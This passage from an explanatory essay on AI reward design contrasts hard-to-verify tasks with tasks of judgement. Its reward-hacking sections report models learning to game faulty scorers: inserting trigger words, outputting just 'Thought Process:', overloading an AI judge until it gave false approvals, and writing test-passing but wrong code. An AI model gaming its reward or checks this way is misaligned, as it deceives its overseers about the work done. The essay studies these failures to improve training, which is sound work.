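# Hard-to-verify tasks and tasks of judgement in AI reward design

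## Where training rewards come from and how they are exploited

Reward design is the choice of how to score an AI system's outputs during training, which adjusts the system to produce more of whatever scores well. Some tasks, such as sums, are easy to score because a program can check the answer against an answer key. A long proof, a piece of research code or a medical diagnosis also has a right answer, but establishing it may take an expert days or require following the patient for years. A short story or a piece of personal advice has no answer key, because success means that suitable people think well of it. Developers tend to fall back on people's approval to score both of these harder kinds of task, but approval goes wrong differently in each.

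### How a score changes a model

A large language model is first trained on an enormous body of writing to predict which fragment of text comes next. At that stage it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then goes on to executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further, first on example answers to copy and then, usually, with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only a way to score the answers the model writes.

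The procedure is a loop. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number, the reward. An update to the model's parameters then makes the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable, and the loop moves on to other prompts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, give the formula for a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the push on answer *i* is

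$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the answers to that prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answer gets a push of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers score the same, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

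Only the score enters this calculation. A wrong answer that somehow earns a 1 gets the same +1.73.

### Three sources of the score

The first source is human approval. Asking people to write ideal answers is slow and expensive, and people often find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, explain how such choices become a reward. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater's preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

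$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 between the scores gives about 95%. Developers find the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. If raters picked A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is close to 1.

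Developers cannot ask a person to judge every answer produced in training, so they fit a reward model to the choices raters have already made. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it can score answers no rater has seen. Liu and colleagues note that the choices determine only the gaps between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1, so no particular score means "correct".

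A recorded preference shows which answer a rater chose, but not why. In one pair from the running example, someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because it gave the right name, or perhaps because it was careful.

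The second source is a checkable outcome, a result that shows whether an answer succeeded regardless of anyone's opinion of it. The simplest check extracts the model's final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which compare what parts of the program do with what they should do. For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses in games. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

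According to the same guide, this method removes the errors of a learned reward model and can fail only when an incorrect answer passes the check. But matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which can look harmless. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests tend to accept wrong answers instead. On 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed the tests. Even Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may mistranslate the original problem.

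The third source is an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The judge may give the whole answer a single pass or fail, or score it against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues against a single pass or fail because it gives no partial credit to an answer that meets some requirements and fails others.

Judges are attractive partly because they are cheap. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, estimated that scoring 1,000 health tasks cost $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B, against $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 under a more thorough procedure. When they trained models with a range of judges, the judge that agreed best with expensive reference judges was not always the best one to train with. A model trained with GPT oss 20B as the judge scored 0.37 on a mixed set of health questions, while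 one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT oss 20B had agreed more closely with the references. The reference judges also marked the final results, so a bias shared by all the judges could have distorted these scores without being detected. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is evidently an incomplete guide to how it will perform as a reward.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising what the designer meant it to measure. Some researchers use a stricter definition, which also requires real performance to fall. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), following earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, defines hacking as occurring between two points in training if the scorer accepts more answers at the later point but fewer are correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) likewise requires the true objective to fall. The broader definition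 also covers runs in which the reward keeps rising while real performance stalls, which is common and wastes the training.

A scorer's mistakes mostly average out if they are random. Suppose a scorer wrongly accepts 20% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20% of right ones, at random. Right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.2. The gap is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect scorer, so the model learns more slowly but still moves towards right answers. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose result Gupta and Joshi report, flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a training run, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they flipped 30%.

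Training can amplify scoring mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and one answer in fifty contains that phrase at the start of training. The scorer's initial error rate is at most 2%. But if all four answers to a hard prompt are wrong and one contains the phrase, that answer receives the full +1.73. The update makes the phrase a little more probable, so more answers in later batches contain it and are rewarded for it. The phrase is also far easier to learn than the mathematics. Without training, the phrase would keep appearing in about 2% of sampled answers, but training can push that share towards 100%. Selection on the score is enough to cause this, without any intention to cheat.

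In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect checker to test how such errors affect training. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, which let them track true accuracy throughout. With the clean checker, two small models improved from a success rate of roughly 20% to about 90%. Random errors at moderate rates delayed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under the clean checker.

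Answers that opened with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct working, but to get the word "python" in, the model started writing code-like text followed by an invented output. Because that text earned full reward, the model's ability to do the sum decayed. In the experiments, two things largely predicted the damage: how often the rewarded behaviour initially appeared, and whether answers that showed it tended to be better or worse than average. The overall error rate predicted it poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer initially made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse training results.

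Similar failures have also turned up unplanned, outside artificial tests that use planted words. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that some AI judges would approve a response consisting only of a colon. In one training run against a judge with similar weaknesses, 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent in training learned to overload the AI judge with irrelevant material until it gave false approvals. Adding a style check stopped that exploit.

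*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that training is robust to false acceptances and that any hacking comes from the original model, while the other holds that training amplifies false acceptances. The paper's experiments suggest that it matters which errors a scorer makes, since two repairs that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar view from the wider literature. An error does serious harm when the model can find and reproduce it, and many errors don't meet that condition. In the arithmetic experiments, the model did not exploit a trigger word that earned the false reward only half the time. Gupta and Joshi's evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The mechanism seems secure to me in both arithmetic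 and large systems, but nobody can yet predict from a scorer's description how badly a given run will go.

Rewards based on human approval can be exploited in the same way. A reward model learns to score answers and makes systematic errors of its own, and a person can approve a wrong answer because it looks right. Developers often respond by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty as a guard against exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. It limits how far training can move the model towards exploiting an error, but it doesn't correct the error.

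### "Verifiable" and "non-verifiable" tasks

Developers commonly sort tasks by whether a check is available. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes a reward system with two branches. One is for verifiable tasks, where the developers can reliably assess correctness. The other is for non-verifiable tasks and uses learned preference models and some fixed constraints. A language model does part of the answer checking for verifiable tasks, so the division does not depend on whether a model produces the score.

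Labelling tasks "verifiable" or "non-verifiable" is fine as a description of engineering practice, but it causes trouble as a claim about the tasks themselves. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) calls a task verifiable when its correctness can be objectively measured against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable "when the evaluation criteria are subjective", as in aesthetics and creativity. It says that most tasks fall into one group or the other. Consider a new forty-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose, with no answer key or formal version. Whether the argument has a gap does not depend on who reads it, so the criteria are not subjective. But the developer has no check to run, so the reward has to come from preference models, human feedback or an AI judge. The paper assigns these sources to subjective tasks, so the proof is grouped with poems.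 This does not affect the paper's own experiments, which all use mathematics problems with known answers, but a developer who took the definition literally would have no reason to look for a better check on the proof.

Plesner and colleagues assume the opposite. They imagine an ideal scorer that returns the true verdict on every criterion, including helpfulness as well as correctness. Under this assumption, disagreement between human raters is a sign of human imperfection. That is reasonable when two doctors disagree over a drug dose, but much less obviously so when two readers disagree over whether a reply was too blunt.

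*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the two problems. It proves that a reward contains no noise from subjective disagreement if people agree on what counts as correct and a fast check exists. A forty-page proof meets the first condition but has no fast check. A faster checker would not solve the problem for a poem, because people disagree about what counts as correct.

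When a task has no automatic check, it may have a right answer that is hard to establish, or the judgement of suitable people may itself be the standard of success. Reward designers have to decide which case applies and what mix of human approval and checks should supply the reward, given that a model can learn in training to exploit the scorer's errors.

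## Two different reasons a task resists checking

A forty-page proof and a joke both lack an automatic check, but for different reasons. If the proof has a gap, it is still broken even when ten referees miss the gap and praise the argument. A joke's funniness depends on its audience, so if the people it is for understand it and still don't find it funny, it isn't funny.

Proving a theorem is a hard-to-verify task, meaning that there is a fact about whether the output succeeds, but establishing that fact is expensive, slow or difficult. People's approval is evidence about the fact, and it can be bad evidence. Writing a joke is an evaluative task, meaning that success consists in suitable people judging the output to be good, and there is no further fact that their judgement is evidence about.

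### Which way the dependence runs

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. Either way, the gods love all the pious things and nothing else, so a complete list of what they love would not settle the question. The two answers differ on which explains the other, the piety or the love. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the "order of determination".

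If a jury finds that a defendant robbed a bank, but the defendant was in another city that day, the jury is wrong even if its vote was unanimous. A chess club electing a treasurer can't be wrong in that way, because the vote itself determines who is treasurer. If most members vote for Smith, no investigation could reveal that Jones was the real winner.

An investigation could still reveal that someone miscounted or that strangers voted. Individual verdicts can also be wrong in an evaluative task, which is why the definition is limited to suitable people. If a rater misses the reference in a joke, or reads it after two hundred others, their verdict is a poor measure of the standard, even though the standard is itself a matter of judgement.

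The test is whether every suitable judge could be mistaken in rejecting an output. If they could, there is a fact about the output that doesn't depend on their opinion. The proof passes this test because a whole field can misread an argument. But if the right audience understands the joke and doesn't laugh, it makes no sense to ask whether they are mistaken about its being funny.

Evaluative tasks do involve some facts, which makes some of them very easy to score. For example, a microphone can record whether an audience laughed. But this only records the audience's verdict, without checking it against anything.

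Whether a task is hard to verify or only messy depends on what counts as success. The forum post *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* considers feedback on a draft essay. It describes finding language models useful for this, but tentatively concludes that this does not show they can do well where success is hard to verify. If success means that the writer finds a suggestion reasonable, the task is messy because nobody could write down rules for what produces that reaction, but it is easy to find out whether the writer had it. It is much harder to verify that the suggestion helps readers reach better-informed views, and a model can learn to please the writer without learning to improve the essay. The post expects some correlation between pleasing the writer and helping readers, but says that it may be weak and that even its direction may depend on the context. A developer who describes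 a task only as "give feedback on writing" therefore has not specified whether success is hard to verify.

### What other classifications separate and merge

Most existing classifications aim to predict which tasks AI systems will learn easily. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. It lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what good solutions are (which Wei labels "objective truth"), checking one solution takes seconds, a checker can handle many solutions at once, its verdicts correlate tightly with real quality, and it can rank solutions by how good they are.

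Speed, scale, noise and gradation are practical features of a check. Agreement is not, and it also differs from objective truth, since everyone can agree on a falsehood and experts can disagree about a question that has an answer. A task can fail on speed alone, as in Wei's example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Whether the diet benefits people has a factual answer, but finding it would take years. A one-line joke for an audience with a shared sense of humour could meet all five conditions, although only the audience's reaction makes it good. The conditions may well predict which tasks are easy to train on, but they don't show whether approval is evidence of success or is itself what counts as success.

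Wei points out that work done in advance, such as preparing an answer key or ample test cases, can make checking easier. In a hard-to-verify task, this work brings the scorer closer to the fact, but for jokes it can only gather more judgements. A record of jokes that people laughed at can't be used as an answer key for a new joke.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to designing test tasks, requires each task to be verifiable, so that a program can reliably separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. It also requires each task to be well-specified, which roughly means that two experts who read the description should write checkers that pass the same solutions. It rejects tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". Both requirements are useful because experts can agree on what counts as success and still have no program to check it, as with the forty-page proof. Experts'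 checkers can also differ on a task that isn't subjective. For example, they will differ if a task says "sort these names" without saying whether to sort by first name or surname, and one more sentence in the description will fix this.

Other classifications merge the two kinds more completely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, classes both commonsense reasoning and ethical deliberation as non-verifiable because neither has answers against which a machine can check correctness. Yet some commonsense questions have factual answers, such as whether a glass of water left in a freezer overnight turns to ice. The survey also warns that in non-verifiable tasks a reward model cannot tell a valid reasoning step from a plausible fabrication by the text alone. The warning applies only if some steps really are fabrications, so in those tasks, at least,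 approval can be mistaken.

Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, comes very close to the order of determination. He distinguishes internal properties, where the ground truth is human judgement, from external ones, where the ground truth is in the world. But he then equates internal with cheap to verify and external with expensive, and his own examples don't fit. His list of cheap cases includes whether a joke is funny, but also whether a sudoku solution is valid and whether a formalised proof is sound, neither of which depends on anyone's judgement. Judgement can be expensive as well. A reader needs many hours to reach a verdict on a long novel, and may revise it a year later. Cost and the direction of dependence vary separately:

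| | Cheap to establish | Costly to establish |
|---|---|---|
| **A fact settles success** | a completed sudoku; a proof in a formal language | a proof in ordinary prose; the benefits of a diet |
| **Judgement settles success** | a one-line joke; the look of an image | a long novel; music written to bear many hearings |

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, proposed another division in 2024, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) treats the division as a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. It is harder to specify what makes the output of a fuzzy task good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Its examples of fuzzy tasks are identifying objects in images and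 deciding what a research paper implies.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also classify tasks by how well people can judge the output. Some criteria are hard to state but easy to apply. Few people could write down rules for deciding whether a pattern of pixels shows a bus, but nearly anyone can see whether it does. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

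The added axis is an improvement, because training on approval depends on how well raters judge and doesn't require them to spell out their criteria. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy draws a related contrast between conventional software, which automates what people can specify, and trained networks, which automate what they can verify. Programmers struggled to write rules for recognising buses, but a network could learn to recognise them from pictures that people had labelled.

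Still, the two axes together don't settle whether judges' verdicts track the right answer or determine it. Bowkis and colleagues treat writing as an easy-to-supervise fuzzy task because people can give a reliable training signal for it. That puts writing in the same category as bus recognition, but the two tasks differ in how judges can be fooled. A trick image can convince every viewer that it contains a bus when it doesn't, whereas suitable readers who have reread a story, thought about it and still admire it have not overlooked anything comparable.

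The scheme also applies "hard to supervise" only to fuzzy tasks. It gives proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task, yet Bowkis and colleagues cite compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make. The criterion for a valid proof is very clear, but reviewers can still misapply it. "Hard to supervise" is more useful if it can apply to crisp tasks too. If human judgement is systematically flawed, there must be something it gets wrong, so the label identifies hard-to-verify tasks whether or not anyone can state the criterion.

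Karpathy lists creative and strategic tasks together among those where AI progress lags because they are less verifiable. But a business strategy eventually makes or loses money, whereas no later event shows that a poem was right. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) relies on the fact that some fuzzy tasks have delayed results. A good company culture document is hard to evaluate directly, but it may affect profit, which the company can measure. Measuring profit works if profit was the aim. If the founders instead wanted a document that their staff would find true to the company, measuring profit replaces an evaluative standard with a factual one, and a model trained on profit would learn a different task.

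Griffin also points out that some checks are unsafe to run, however little money or time they take. The direct test of whether a safety method works on a superintelligent system would be to deploy the system, but if the method failed, the test would cause a disaster. Whether the method works is as much a question of fact as any in engineering, but this test is too dangerous to run.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts areas of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" areas, the main question is whether a quantitative metric improved, and research on making AI more capable has plenty of this. Such metrics make training convenient, but they also don't settle the order of determination, meaning whether people's judgements track the right answer or determine it. For example, a comedian can measure the share of an audience that laughs at new material and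 try to raise it, even though the audience's reaction may be what makes the material funny.

### Resolvable and subjective gaps

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, by Subhabrata Majumdar, attempts to put the distinction into mathematics. Its idea is to separate the uncertainty that more information could remove from the uncertainty that no information could. A task has a prompt $X$ and a target output $Y$. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt; 10 bits is the uncertainty of a draw from 1,024 equally likely outputs. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of those bits that the prompt removes. Dividing one by the other gives the task's "reliability ceiling":

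$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

No model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size, because a model has only the prompt to work from. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

The resolvable gap, $\delta_r$, comes from existing information that someone could supply, such as a codebase or a user's style preferences. The subjective gap, $\delta_u$, comes from anything that has no fixed value because it depends on the reader, the cultural moment or aesthetic judgement.

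Suppose the output starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, or 1,024 candidates, and the prompt settles 6 of those bits, leaving 16 candidates. The ceiling is 6/10, or 0.6. Obtainable context would settle another 3 bits, leaving two candidates and raising the ceiling to 0.9, so the resolvable gap is 0.3. Nothing settles the last bit, so the subjective gap is 0.1 and a model can only guess between the last two candidates.

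Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both gaps are zero, as in formal proofs and arithmetic. If only the resolvable gap is above zero, the task is "ideally verifiable". Medical diagnosis is an example, since further tests can help. Any subjective gap makes a task unverifiable, which is the case for creative writing and open-ended advice. The scheme clearly improves on "verifiable" and "non-verifiable" because it separates cases where a doctor lacks a test result from cases where the judgement depends on a reader's tastes.

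But a task can have many acceptable outputs even when no fact is missing. Suppose eight differently written programs are equally likely and all pass the same tests. The prompt leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about which text the model should write, even though all eight programs are correct. Majumdar accounts for this by counting programs that behave alike as a single output, which removes the 3 bits and returns the ceiling to 1.

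The repair is sensible, but it also works for poems. If a panel of readers would be equally happy with any of eight poems, a developer can group those eight together, which removes their 3 bits too. The grouping depends on what makes the outputs equally good, which is the specification for programs and the readers' verdict for poems. Someone has to answer the Euthyphro question before calculating either gap, so the calculation can't be used to answer it.

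The equation also assumes that the prompt and the context together fix the output completely. This assumption fails when the output depends on chance. A model asked to forecast a fair coin toss next Tuesday faces one bit of uncertainty that no context available today can resolve. The task is still factual rather than a matter of taste, because anyone who sees the toss will know the answer.

The gaps also don't measure how much work checking takes. A prompt may contain everything needed to settle whether a long proof is valid, namely the axioms and the statement of the theorem, and a referee may still need weeks to find the faulty step. The context needed to settle a diagnosis may be an autopsy. "Resolvable" here means resolvable in principle, so a task with no subjective gap can be as hard to score in practice as any other.

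Majumdar also looks for signs of the ceilings in published benchmarks by comparing the best score on each with how closely the top five scores bunch together. On most writing benchmarks, the top scores have bunched well below the maximum. On the mathematics benchmarks where they have bunched, they are nearly perfect. Majumdar takes the low plateaus in writing to suggest that some of the context is unresolvable. But scores also plateau at similar levels on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks whose questions are largely about matters of fact. Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys could be lowering those scores, and noisy graders could be lowering the writing scores, so a plateau is weak evidence that a task is subjective.

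### Five tasks sorted

The proof is the easiest example to classify, because translating it for Lean to check would change only the effort needed to find out whether it is sound. But mathematicians' judgement is plausibly the standard for whether it is elegant.

Diagnosis is also a hard-to-verify task rather than a task of judgement. Doctors do decide by agreement where some conditions begin, such as how high blood pressure must be to count as hypertension. But their agreement only defines the condition, and whether a patient has it depends on the patient's actual blood pressure. A whole panel of doctors could therefore misdiagnose a patient by their own definition.

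Whether the joke is funny is an evaluative question, and the developer needs to specify the audience. Writing a joke for six-year-olds and writing one for tax lawyers are different tasks, and if the lawyers don't laugh at the children's joke, neither group has made a mistake. If a developer pools both groups' ratings, they will look noisy because the task didn't specify whom the joke was for.

Evaluating a research proposal involves both kinds of difficulty. Griffin notes that whether an idea for improving AI capabilities is good is hard to evaluate in isolation, but eventually shows up in benchmark performance. By that criterion, the proposal is hard to verify because reviewers can only forecast whether the experiment will work. Proposals that nobody funds produce no results, so reviewers rarely learn which of their rejections were wrong. Two reviewers can also agree on every likely result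 and still disagree about whether knowing it would be worth two years of a laboratory's time. Part of that disagreement may concern further facts, such as what the result would make possible later, and the rest may be a difference in what they care about.

Advice to leave a job is the hardest of the five to classify. Majumdar would place it with open-ended advice in the unverifiable class, but much of it is factual, such as whether the new employer is solvent and whether the person's savings will cover six months' rent. Whether the person will sleep better in the new job is also a factual question, but the answer comes only later, and nobody will ever observe how things would have gone if they had stayed. The rest is a trade-off, for example between security and interesting work.

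The person may not be able to settle even the trade-off by asking themselves. *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano* imagines an AI system that gives its user a purported proof that a certain fridge is the best choice by the user's own long-term values. The user can't check it, because people don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. The same difficulty would apply to choosing a career.

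A person's long-term values may already exist, like an undiagnosed illness, in which case how to weigh the trade-off is one more hard-to-verify fact. Or those values may be whatever the person would settle on after time, relevant information and honest reflection. Their judgement then sets the standard, but reaching it takes work, and the rating they click a minute after reading the advice is only a rough estimate of it. The second account seems more natural for most personal trade-offs, since people partly decide how much they value security by having to choose. On both accounts, immediate approval is fallible evidence, and it would be a mistake to treat all of the advice as a matter of taste.

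### Is it only a matter of degree?

If real tasks are this mixed, the difference between the two kinds might seem to be one of degree. The time and effort needed for checking rise smoothly from a sum to a clinical trial. Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum, and the subjective gap can take any value from 0 to 1. A developer could reasonably ask for a sliding scale instead of two categories.

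Those scales measure real differences in how hard a fact is to establish, or in how much of a task is evaluative, but they don't turn one kind of criterion into the other. "The employer can pay salaries for the next six months" is still a factual claim when the employer's accounts are hard to obtain, and a joke's funniness is still a matter of taste when more of its audience agrees. Mixed tasks contain both kinds of criteria in varying proportions.

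A fact can have consequences even if nobody will ever check it, contrary to the more practical version of the objection, that such a fact might as well not exist. That objection is nearly right about scoring an output today, because the developer has only people's opinions to go on for both kinds of task. But if raters approve of the bison-and-broccoli diet and a model learns to recommend it, the diet affects the people who follow it whether or not anyone runs the trial. By contrast, once a joke's proper audience has understood and enjoyed it, there is no unexamined fact about its quality that could cause harm later.

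For some criteria, though, it is unclear whether people's judgments determine the right answer or are only evidence of it. Sometimes this is because a word is ambiguous. "Readable" may mean that people understand a text quickly, which a comprehension test can measure, or that they enjoy reading it, and a developer can score the two separately. Ethics is harder because philosophers disagree about what moral standards depend on. Some hold that there are moral facts that everyone could miss, as everyone could miss a gap in a proof, while others hold that moral standards come from what people would endorse on reflection. Rating data can't settle this disagreement, because raters could give the same answers whichever view is right.

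## When there is a right answer but checking it is expensive

Developers can solve some checking problems by spending more money. If checking only takes labour, they can check twice as many answers by hiring twice as many people. Expertise is harder to hire, since very few mathematicians may be able to referee a proof in a narrow field. Money can't shorten the wait to find out whether a patient is alive in five years. Some checks are also dangerous, such as leaving an infection untreated to see if it clears up by itself.

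When a full check would take too much time or money, developers use an easier one, often the opinion of someone who has looked at the output for a few minutes. The easier check misses different things in proofs, research code and diagnoses.

### Convincing proofs and checked proofs

Checking a proof takes labour and expertise, but no waiting or danger, because everything that decides its validity is on the page. Developers can avoid most of the labour by having the model write in a formal language. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its written specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) based its reward on program verifiers, and success on unseen DafnyBench tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The verifier also reports why a program failed, which gives the model more to learn from than a rejection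 alone. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) likewise recommends showing models the verifier's errors and any partial progress. Persuasive comments in the code don't affect the verdict. The first system still includes an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier, presumably because a program can satisfy a verifier in ways the system's designers didn't want.

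Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, which no such verifier can read. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train a substitute. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a language model, which they call the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the experts' score was $s$ and the prediction $s'$, the reward was

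$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

so a prediction of 0.5 for a worthless proof earned 0.5.

Under this reward, the verifier could receive full marks for correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if it cited a fault that wasn't there. The team then trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the reward by its score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier.

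The verifier's score then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to grade its own work, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate self-assessment. If the verifier finds an error, a model that reports the error can still receive 0.24, while one that rates its proof as perfect receives nothing. This is a sensible incentive for honesty, but if the verifier misses the error, a model that wrongly rates its proof as perfect can receive the full reward of 1.

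The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs. For the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit of 16 rounds.

Repeated checks work well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw has a 17% chance of getting past eight checks and less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting past 64. But repeating checks with the same model doesn't help with flaws that the model always misses. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labelling with an automatic process that marked a proof correct if repeated checks found no legitimate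 fault. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, a proof whose only flaws were ones the verifier always misses would still have been labelled correct in the next round's training data.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such blind spots are in more advanced mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training judged 888 proofs written by AI models, and leading models then judged the same proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs, but also 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted only 26.7% of the invalid proofs, but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. It also often rejected invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. It rejected 73.3% of them overall, but only 55.1% with an explanation that matched the experts'.

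At these rates, if half the proofs in a batch were valid, 39% of those Opus 4.8 accepted would be wrong. Ordinary batches are probably easier to grade, because the researchers deliberately kept proofs on which an automatic verifier had wavered. The verifier they trained did better than GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs, but it needed about 2,000 expert annotations. *ProofVerifier* (2026) argues that needing this much human annotation limits how far such training can grow, and instead uses a large set of lower-grade labels that people audit. This saves labour, but mistakes that the audit misses will still train the verifier to accept bad proofs.

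### Code that passes its tests

Tests make code look much easier to check than a prose proof. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR investigated how much the tests miss. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches meant to fix real bugs in three open-source projects. The main analysis covered patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

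The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score. They would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

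Maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. Two of the reasons are factual errors that the tests missed: the patch doesn't fix the bug, or it breaks other code. The third is code quality, which covers verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. Quality is largely a matter of the maintainers' judgement, although some complaints about it are also predictions that the code will be hard to change later. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The reasons also varied by model. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more passing patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also more that passed without properly fixing the bug.

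The low human baseline suggests that maintainers are fussy or inconsistent about the last details. To allow for this, METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The AI patches' scores were still roughly half of what the test results implied, so fussiness alone doesn't explain the gap. METR points out that better prompting or a chance to respond to comments might close much of it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

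Research code is harder to check than these patches, whose human-written versions changed about 17 lines on average. Suppose a script accidentally copies some test questions into a model's training data. The script runs without errors and passes every unit test. The reported result is better than it should be, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for a bug. Finding the bug takes someone who understands the experiment, and confirming its effect means running the experiment again.

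### Diagnoses that nobody follows up

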